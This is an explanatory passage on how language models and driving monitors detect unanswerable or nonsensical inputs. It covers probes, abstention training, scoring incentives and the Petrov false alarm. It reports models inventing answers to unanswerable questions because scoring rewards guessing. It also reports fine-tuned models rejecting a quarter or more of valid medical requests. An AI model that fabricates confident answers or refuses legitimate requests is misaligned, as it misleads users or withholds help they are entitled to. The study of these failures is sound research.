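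Liu and colleagues looked for signs of recognition by interrupting the models' reasoning at several points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model correctly replied "I don't know" at one of these points. It also did so in some of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. They then asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. This second test is weaker evidence of recognition, because the models may have found the flaw only after the request revealed that there was one.

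Written reasoning is also an imperfect record. Anthropic has asked whether the steps its model Claude writes down are the ones it used, or a plausible argument for an answer it reached another way.

### Signals inside the network

As a language model processes a question, each layer computes a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. Liu and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes grew more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

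Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found that a model's internal values differ between possible and impossible questions even before it produces its first word. The impossible questions broke a formal rule of maths or programming. One asked for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they looked for a single direction in these values along which the two kinds of question differ. Ranking questions by their position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.939.

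The signal can affect the reply, at least in some models. Du and Hu altered it while four of the models were answering. Pushing the internal values in the "impossible" direction made the models object to some valid questions, and pushing the values the other way made the models answer some impossible questions they had previously challenged. In Mistral 7B, the push changed the response 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a push of the same size in a random direction. Results for the other three models were less consistent, and on maths one of them showed no clear effect either way.

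The models could already decline requests, because developers train them to refuse harmful ones. Earlier research had traced these refusals to another direction in the same space. Du and Hu found that the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore seems to do little to make it reject impossible ones. Du and Hu call this a routing failure, meaning that the information exists but does not reach the part of the network that produces a refusal. However, they did not test every mechanism that might lead a model to abstain.

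The result also does not cover every kind of nonsensical input. Steering had a weaker effect when a question was sound but the accompanying text lacked the answer. For questions with false premises, Du and Hu tested only whether they could detect the signal, not whether changing it altered the reply.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the decision to answer or abstain builds up through a model's layers. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score of any other word. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases.

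The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, but it stayed positive for 27% of them. The parts of the network that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the separate contribution of each part, not just their sum. It was right about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores. It also cut the rate of false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network evidently loses some of the information about unanswerable questions when it adds the contributions together.

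### Known names that switch off a refusal

A model can also answer because an internal check gives the wrong result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a check in Claude in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features favours declining to answer and is active by default. When a question names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and the model answers.

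The check fails when the model has seen a name often but does not know the fact in question. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacked the answer. The researchers also activated the "known" features for a person unfamiliar to the model, which then claimed that he played chess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features for athletes, films and other subjects. The features came from a model trained only to predict text, yet altering the same features in the chat version changed how often it refused to answer. This suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

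Such features measure whether a name is familiar, not whether the question makes sense. They might stop a model from describing an invented battle, but probably not from answering "How much does Tuesday weigh?", because every word in that question is familiar. They may help explain why models respond to rare real concepts much as they do to invented ones. In the Karpathy case, the model answered because the check treated a familiar name as a known answer, not because the model detected a problem and ignored it.

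### Disagreement among repeated answers

Doubt that does not appear in a single reply may show up when a user asks the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. "It began in 1862" and "The year was 1862" belong to one group, so differences in wording do not count as disagreement. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the semantic entropy is

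−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … ).

Suppose a user asks a model ten times for the year of an invented battle. The model answers 1862 five times, 1863 three times and 1864 twice. The entropy of these answers is about 1.49 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers are 1862, the entropy is zero, even though the battle never happened.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that are arbitrary and so tend to vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned something false, or always makes the same assumption about a missing detail, its answers are consistent and the method misses the error. Ten replies correctly saying that the battle never happened would also have an entropy of zero, so a low value cannot show whether the model accepted or rejected a false premise.

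Nguyen and colleagues found that semantic entropy was at best slightly better than chance at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an average AUROC between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. Finding wrong answers to ordinary questions is a different task, so its success there does not conflict with this result.

### Illogical requests about familiar drugs

The question about Tylenol comes from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*. They chose drugs with one brand name and one generic name because their earlier research had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. They then asked five models to write text that treated the two names as different drugs.

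GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and Llama 3 70B, the most resistant, rejected only 21. All five models are now old, so these rates do not describe current assistants.

The models' knowledge of drug names rules out ignorance as the main explanation, but the test does not show whether they used that knowledge when processing the request. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could reject requests, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32. The instruction contained no facts about the drugs, so the models must have been able to apply their existing knowledge. The instruction may have worked by making refusal acceptable, by hinting that something might be wrong, or both.

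Adding a reminder to recall the relevant facts helped further. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. Llama 3 8B shifted from complying to refusing, but it refused 33 requests without giving the right reason. Those responses were more suitable but didn't show that it had located the problem.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections. In tests on cancer drugs absent from the training examples, GPT-4o mini rejected 100 of 100 requests, up from 12, and gave a correct reason in 79. Llama 3 8B rejected 99, up from 30, and gave a correct reason in 70. The training also helped with other pairs of equivalent names, such as writers' real names and their pseudonyms.

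However, after training, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues say the training did not cause over-rejection, partly because the models explained their refusals and kept their scores on general tests. But rejecting a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical assistant. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

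### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure gains by guessing, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models still invent answers. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to favour models that guess. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), listed which popular tests give credit for "I don't know". The 2026 paper's survey found that the vast majority of tests mark answers only as right or wrong.

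On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that the model can adjust to it. With a confidence target of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

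p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.6 points on average, but one that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average. The rule has the same form as Chow's, with the scoring stated in the question. For any other target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so a target of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points.

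The invented figures below show how the penalty can reverse a ranking of two models that answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with the 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 120 = −60 |
| Abstains when unsure | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A straight answer to a nonsensical question loses 3 points under this rule but none under ordinary scoring. Ordinary scoring may even discourage models from questioning premises, since most tests contain only answerable questions and objecting to one of those earns no points.

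Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a simple safeguard. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. Like semantic entropy, the safeguard does not catch errors that the model makes consistently.

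A model's own threshold for answering can be far below 75%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. It abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. Stating a threshold can therefore change how often a model abstains, but, as with Chow's rule, the result depends on how accurate the model's confidence is.

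The incentive account explains why developers have had little reason to train models to abstain, but it does not show how much of any model's guessing comes from the way tests are scored. Models also learn to abstain in some situations despite this incentive, as Claude's default refusal shows.

### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer can build the same incentive into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its better-rewarded responses more likely. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, a smaller reward c for an abstention, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximised this reward would answer only when its chance of being right was greater than c.

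In practice, standard training methods often failed to produce this behaviour. With c set to 0.4, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once nearly all attempts at a problem are abstentions, they nearly all earn the same reward, so training has little to compare and the model stays where it is. Arora and colleagues instead trained models to maximise

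(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong).

As the probability of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that has almost stopped solving problems still has a strong incentive to attempt them.

With this method, they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model had solved at most 20.9% of the problems before, so it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers.

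All these problems had answers, so the training taught the model to recognise tasks beyond its ability, not flawed questions. Some of the benefit still carried over to AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises and missing details. The model's average F1 score for abstention there rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, while a standard assistant version scored 0.590. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, with a maximum of 1.

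Rewarding caution can also increase success. The researchers trained a model to play Minesweeper, a game that ends if the player uncovers a hidden mine. Without a reward for playing safe, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing the game, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%.

### Training on a single problem

Li and Gu used only the payphone problem. They made two copies of a model and told one to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest. They gave the second copy no such instruction, but trained it to bring its word probabilities closer to those of the first. After ten rounds of adjustment, the second copy abstained far more often without being told to. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B on 744 test questions.

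| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Answered answerable questions correctly | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The training changed what the model did after detecting a problem. Probes fitted to the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. The share of cases in which the model, while reasoning, identified a problem and still gave an unsupported answer fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version instead, the model abstained no more often than before training.

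The improvement extended to history and to graduate-level science, where the abstention rate nearly tripled to 72.5%. Most of these test questions lack a necessary detail, as the payphone problem does, so they do not show whether the training would help with a category mistake. The researchers also tried six other problems, and the two on which the instructed and uninstructed copies differed least produced almost no improvement. Longer training made the models more likely to abstain on difficult but valid science questions.

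The method depends on a model that already abstains when told it may. If the model cannot detect the problem even with that instruction, the uninstructed copy can learn nothing useful from the instructed one.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the models while they were reasoning, without retraining them. When a probe indicated that a question was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop if the model was relying on assumptions. Across the five models, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and rose slightly for one model.

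When Qwen3 8B was made to finish early without the warning, it invented answers to 30% of unanswerable problems, up from 17%. Stopping a model that keeps repeating its reasoning may only make it guess sooner.

The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3 14B with a threshold set using school maths problems. It wrongly stopped the model on 3% to 6% of answerable problems in two test collections, but on about 40% in two others that differed more from those school problems.

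Xie and colleagues propose counting expressions of doubt instead. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that appeared more often when models worked on unanswerable problems. Every 250 tokens, their program checks how frequent these phrases have been so far and stops the reasoning if they exceed a limit. It sets the limit by a form of conformal prediction, using only answerable problems, so that it should wrongly stop at most a chosen share of them, such as 5%. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds only if later problems come from the same source.

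Averaged over 12 models, this rule stopped the reasoning on 49% to 75% of unanswerable problems in four collections and on 3% to 6% of answerable ones, although most of the problems came from sources that were not used to set the limit. It did worst on a collection of short problems, where the reasoning often ended before the first check. The rule needs no access to a model's internal values, but it can detect only doubts that the model writes down, so it misses a nonsensical problem if the model writes none.

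## Familiar objects in the wrong setting: checks based on general knowledge

A Tesla's screen once showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a nearby lorry was carrying traffic lights, all of them switched off. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. In both cases the software identified the objects correctly but treated them as instructions to traffic.

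Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call a scene a semantic anomaly when each part is familiar but the combination changes what the parts mean. Training data often don't help systems recognise these anomalies, because common driving image datasets do not distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore.

The methods described so far have little to detect when a lorry is carrying traffic lights. Both objects resemble the training pictures, so a distance score can stay low. The software has also correctly identified a traffic light, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would raise no alarm. A person uses other knowledge, for example that lorries carry goods and that a traffic light being transported does not direct traffic.

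### Hand-written common sense

Leilani Gilpin, a computer scientist then at MIT, tried to give machines some of this knowledge in programs called reasonableness monitors. Gilpin argues in *Reasonableness Monitors* that each part of a machine should be able to explain what the parts around it are doing. If a part can't find an explanation, that is evidence of a fault.

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, describes a monitor for programs that describe pictures in words. Suppose such a program reports that a mailbox is crossing the street. The monitor picks out the actor and the verb. It then looks up "cross" in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts, and follows the links to one of a few basic actions, in this case moving. It also places the actor in a broad category, such as person, animal, vehicle or object. A hand-written rule allows people, animals and vehicles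 to move by themselves, but not other objects, so the monitor rejects the report and gives the reason.

The monitor accepts a report that the mailbox crossed the street in a hurricane, because a hurricane can push an object. Gilpin had to add hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods to the rules by hand. The rules resemble the markers Chomsky once proposed for verbs and have the same drawback, which is that somebody must supply them.

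A second version of the monitor judged the plans of a self-driving car. A script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and Gilpin reduced them to 90. In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin (2019) reports that the monitor correctly judged all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four traffic light states, three car movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin finds this unsurprising with so few combinations and expects more errors on a working vehicle.

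In the same study, 100 people rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. But a convincing explanation can still rest on a wrong description. If a car's vision software reports a stop sign and the car plans to stop, the plan agrees with the driver's manual, even if the sign is a picture on a billboard.

Rules about how other road users behave can sometimes reveal that vision software has described a scene wrongly. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) uses the rule that vehicles in a lane should be standing still if their light is red. A program compares the colour that the vision software reports with what nearby vehicles are doing, and corrects the colour if the two conflict. It can't make this comparison on an empty road. The method improved results in simulated traffic, but the size of the gain depended on how often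 the rules applied.

### DARPA's plan for machine common sense

In October 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published its ideas for a programme on machine common sense in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018). The paper lists four uses for machine common sense, one of which is to check whether any AI system's actions are reasonable and safe, especially in new situations.

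Gunning doubted that people could write down all the necessary knowledge. The Cyc project had been trying to do so for 35 years and covered a great deal, but had not produced a generally useful service. Gunning's main explanation is that Cyc's concepts had sharp boundaries and never quite matched the concepts people use. Developers also had to adapt them to each new application.

The paper proposes two ways for machines to learn common sense instead. One system would learn from experience about objects, places and other agents, as children do in their first 18 months. Psychologists study what infants know by showing them impossible events, such as an object that moves without anything touching it, and looking for signs of surprise. Researchers could test this system similarly. The other system would read the web and answer questions about everyday matters. Large language models also learn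 from web text, and within five years of the paper researchers were using one as a monitor.

### A language model as the monitor

Elhafsi and colleagues built their monitor from two existing models. Twice a second, an object detector turned the view from a simulated car into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". They then prompted a language model, text-davinci-003, to assess whether each item was common on the road, whether it could affect the car's behaviour, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example about a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

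The researchers compared this monitor with two detectors of the older kind. SCOD estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the picture looks. The simulation contained 50 anomalies. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on normal views that raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on lorries | Strange objects, such as an elephant | False alarms |
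|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

SCOD did best on the lorries, apparently because the simulated vehicle happened to be a Tesla Cybertruck, which the object detector often failed to recognise.

The scoring was generous because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, five independent checks of an ordinary scene would produce at least one alarm 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵). The language model's overall detection rate of 92% therefore probably overstates how well it recognises anomalies. Its lead over the Mahalanobis distance is still real, because that method was scored the same way and had almost the same false-alarm rate, but caught only 48% of the anomalies overall.

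At ordinary junctions with traffic lights, the false-alarm rate was 46%. With two checks a second, that is almost one false alarm every second, more than drivers would tolerate.

Many of the errors came from the descriptions. The object detector sometimes reported billboards that did not exist, so a real stop sign was described to the language model as a picture of one. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

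The language model seldom detected wrong descriptions. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, it flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD flagged 80% with a similar rate of false alarms. A wrong description can be plausible, so a plausibility check will accept it, but an uncertainty measure such as SCOD may still flag it. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of monitor together.

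The language model itself made some of the errors. It accepted one stop sign on a billboard because a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. It also raised a false alarm about a building by the road. In both cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed its answer.

### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

A monitor also has to apply its knowledge at the right moment. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) argue that research has concentrated on collecting everyday facts and neglected when and how to use them. They think common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts a routine, such as the one people follow for much of their driving.

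Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide the work in a similar way in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast detector checks for anything unusual, and a slower language model then assesses whether it matters.

The fast detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, e. It compares e with the lists e₁, e₂ and so on from earlier, uneventful trips. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

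−max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖),

where the maximum is over all the stored lists. The fraction is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and smaller if they differ. Suppose the best match for "a traffic light at a junction" is 0.95 and the best match for "a traffic light on a lorry" is 0.70. The scores are −0.95 and −0.70, so the second scene is the more anomalous. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes would pass.

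This is a nearest-neighbour score like those used on pictures, but it compares descriptions. A phrase such as "on a lorry" states how two familiar objects are related, so the relation can affect the score. When the stored trips included enough kinds of ordinary object, the fast detector was more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying unusual scenes, even when it used a model with only 110 million parameters.

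Many unusual scenes are harmless. In a test about an air taxi, the slow model, GPT-4, had to separate dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, from harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path. It was right 79% of the time when it answered immediately and 90% when it first reasoned about each object.

Reasoning takes time, and a moving vehicle may lose its chance to avoid a danger while it waits. Sinha and colleagues therefore had their drone plan several escape routes in advance, such as landing in a field or in a car park. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the drone follows the opening stretch that all the available escape routes share, which usually makes it slow down. This stretch lasts for a fixed period, long enough for the slow model to reply. The drone then takes the route the model chooses, or resumes its trip if the model finds no danger.

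In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing place that the model had chosen. An earlier method, which kept escape routes open but ignored the delay, succeeded in 23% of flights, and planning an escape only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. The researchers also proved that their method always gets the drone to the chosen place in time if the drone moves as its model predicts and the reply arrives before the period ends.

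The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the reply. When the researchers timed the components for a real drone, finding the objects and computing the list of numbers took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-4's reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average. A car at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds and more than 500 in 18.9. Faster models shorten the wait, but the slow model never runs if the fast detector misses the anomaly. The detector might miss a swarm of birds, for example, which is a hazard to an air taxi but has a description close to that of a single bird.

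### Tests on real road scenes

Later models can examine a picture directly, which avoids the loss of detail in a list of phrases, but they still make mistakes about meaning. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports two examples from GPT-4o. The model classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as an important safety reminder. It also flagged a lorry carrying a traffic light, but only because the lorry was out of line, not because of the traffic light.

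In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) present SAVANT, a method intended to make such models more thorough. A model first describes four aspects of a photograph separately: the street, the signs and signals, the things that can move, and the weather and light. It then re-examines the photograph alongside its four descriptions and decides whether anything is out of place.

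On real road photographs, Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 62% of anomalies when asked only whether the scene was anomalous. With SAVANT it detected 90%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 85%. Better-worded instructions raised accuracy to 88%, but the five queries for each photograph took about 18 seconds.

To reduce the delay, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to give the verdict in one step. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 94%, and it answered in only 0.08 seconds. Gemini had drafted the training and test labels, which people then corrected. The small model may therefore have learned some patterns specific to that labelling as well as how to recognise anomalies.

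The small model caught 91% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal photographs. Half of the test photographs were anomalous. Anomalies are much rarer in ordinary driving, so most of the model's alarms there would be false.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge descriptions of 12 scenes that had caused trouble for real vehicles. The models' confidence that a scene contained an anomaly varied widely. It was 18%, 60%, 85% and 85% for a lorry carrying traffic lights, and ranged from 14% to 95% for stop signs printed on the back of a lorry.

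This test is weak evidence of how well the models would do on the road. It included no normal scenes, so it could not measure false alarms. The researchers also gave the object detector phrases describing the anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", but a detector in a car would not have such a phrase for something new.

### Judging the scene and the action together

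An alarm about a strange scene does not mean that the machine will do anything wrong. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials they added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of these trials, mostly in agreement with human judgement. But the robot failed less often in the flagged trials (52%) than in the unflagged ones (68%).

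*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the scene and the vehicle's action together, so the same strange scene can be normal or anomalous depending on what the car does.

| Scene | Suitable action | Unsuitable action |
|---|---|---|
| A video billboard at night shows a car with glowing brake lights | Keep the same speed and lane | Brake hard |
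| A fire hose full of water lies across the lane | Stop and wait for a signal to proceed | Drive over the hose |

The first mistake is a needless reaction and the second is a missed hazard. A system that raised an alarm for every strange scene would be wrong whenever the car responded appropriately.

In the first of the monitor's two steps, a model that handles both pictures and text is given 2.5 seconds of video and chooses whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The video ends before the car's decisive action, because a model shown the outcome may treat whatever the car did as correct. InternVL3.5, one of the models tested, chose the expected action in 22 of 72 clips when shown only the early part and in 39 when shown the whole clip.

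In the second step, the monitor compares this expectation with the car's movement. If the car should have stopped, for example, stopping or waiting is acceptable and driving on is an anomaly. The rule treats continuing and slowing down as equivalent, so it cannot flag a car that only slows for a picture of a stop sign.

The researchers tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips and compared it with a single-step version that judged the video alone.

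| Result | Video alone | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Unsuitable actions caught, out of 110 | 59 (recall 0.536) | 85 (recall 0.773) |
| False alarms on 125 suitable actions | 9 | 15 |

The two-step monitor also received a separate description of the car's movement and an explicit rule for comparing it with the expectation, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from forming the expectation first.

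In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions (0.929) but only 19 of 40 missed hazards (0.475). The comparison was correct in 180 of the 181 cases where the expectation was right, so the main difficulty was working out what the scene required.

Missed hazards can be the more dangerous kind of error. Adejumo and colleagues based 42 of their 112 pairs of scenarios on documented incidents, including one behind a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo. They cite a manufacturer's report in the records of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (recall 26E026), which covers 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them drive onto a flooded road. Water and roads are both familiar, but a flooded road requires the car to stop, and a monitor that classed continuing as normal would raise no alarm.

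Because the clips were generated, it is uncertain how the monitor would perform on real roads. The researchers also chose the wording of one instruction by testing more than 30 versions on the same 235 clips, which may have raised the scores. A model they trained on some groups of scenes was about 73% accurate on other groups, but 94% accurate when the training data included other versions of the test scenes. A monitor can therefore do well on known anomalies but less well on new ones.

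It is also far too slow to intervene, for example by stopping a car before it enters a flood. The median delay was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre chip, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. It could still help engineers search recordings for mistakes.

Even a fast monitor may miss the same things as the system it checks, especially if both depend on the same camera. In one of the scenes used by Loukas and colleagues, a dense spray of water partly hid a pedestrian dummy from the car. The phrase prepared for the object detector mentioned workers spraying water from tanker lorries, but no pedestrian. All four language models rated the scene as anomalous with at least 70% confidence, but an alarm about the water would not alert the car to the possibility that someone was standing behind the spray.

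## Is a general notion of "this doesn't make sense" missing from machines?

A monitor for a self-driving car can dismiss a traffic light on a lorry if it has some knowledge of what lorries do. People often use knowledge that is much less directly related to the input. During the Cold War, for example, a Soviet officer rejected a satellite warning partly because of his beliefs about how wars begin.

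### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where warnings from a new satellite system were checked. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and reports of four more followed. Petrov decided the warning was false. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, quotes his reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, enough to cripple the Soviet Union before it could strike back.

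No missiles arrived. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the alarm. In their reconstruction, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were lined up that night, and high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into sensors built to detect hot rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb such background light, but near the equinox the same angle let clouds reflect sunlight towards the satellite. The system counted more launches as different clouds caught the sun.

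Petrov had other reasons for doubt. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he distrusted the satellite technology, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, adds in a case study that the system gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because it should not have been able to do so in those conditions. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and twelve of the satellites had already failed. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

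The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Forden and colleagues estimate that the ground radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. According to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of their article, Petrov decided in less than five minutes and largely on a guess.

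Petrov also had less power than he does in the popular story. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the reconstruction: "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Petrov worked several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and alerts went up the chain automatically. Podvig says the leadership would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He still thinks it took courage for Petrov to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was proud of.

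### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The stated certainty was 99.9% (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had detected the rising moon. Wright points out that it had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where an attack would appear. The system's designers had not considered the moon, but scientists found a reliable fix within a few weeks.

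The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York at the time, so an attack on the United States made little sense, as Sweeney (2022) notes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. In a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander named Slemon called off the alert after asking where Khrushchev was. Wright warns that accounts of the reaction differ, from a calm check of the equipment to something close to panic, so the visit may have mattered less than this version suggests.

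Anyone who read a newspaper could have known where Khrushchev was, but a radar has no input for that kind of information. Whatever calculation produced the 99.9% also didn't account for the moon.

### The calculation in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much the verdict depends on whether a system allows for its own failure. For a report of five missiles, the odds of an attack against a false alarm are

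P(attack) × P(five reported | attack) / [P(no attack) × P(five reported | no attack)].

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that the probability of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and that 1 attack in 1,000 would show only five missiles. The numerator is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸. Since P(no attack) is almost 1, the denominator is nearly equal to the probability of a false alarm of this kind.

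| Probability of such a false alarm | Odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 10,000 to 1 for an attack |
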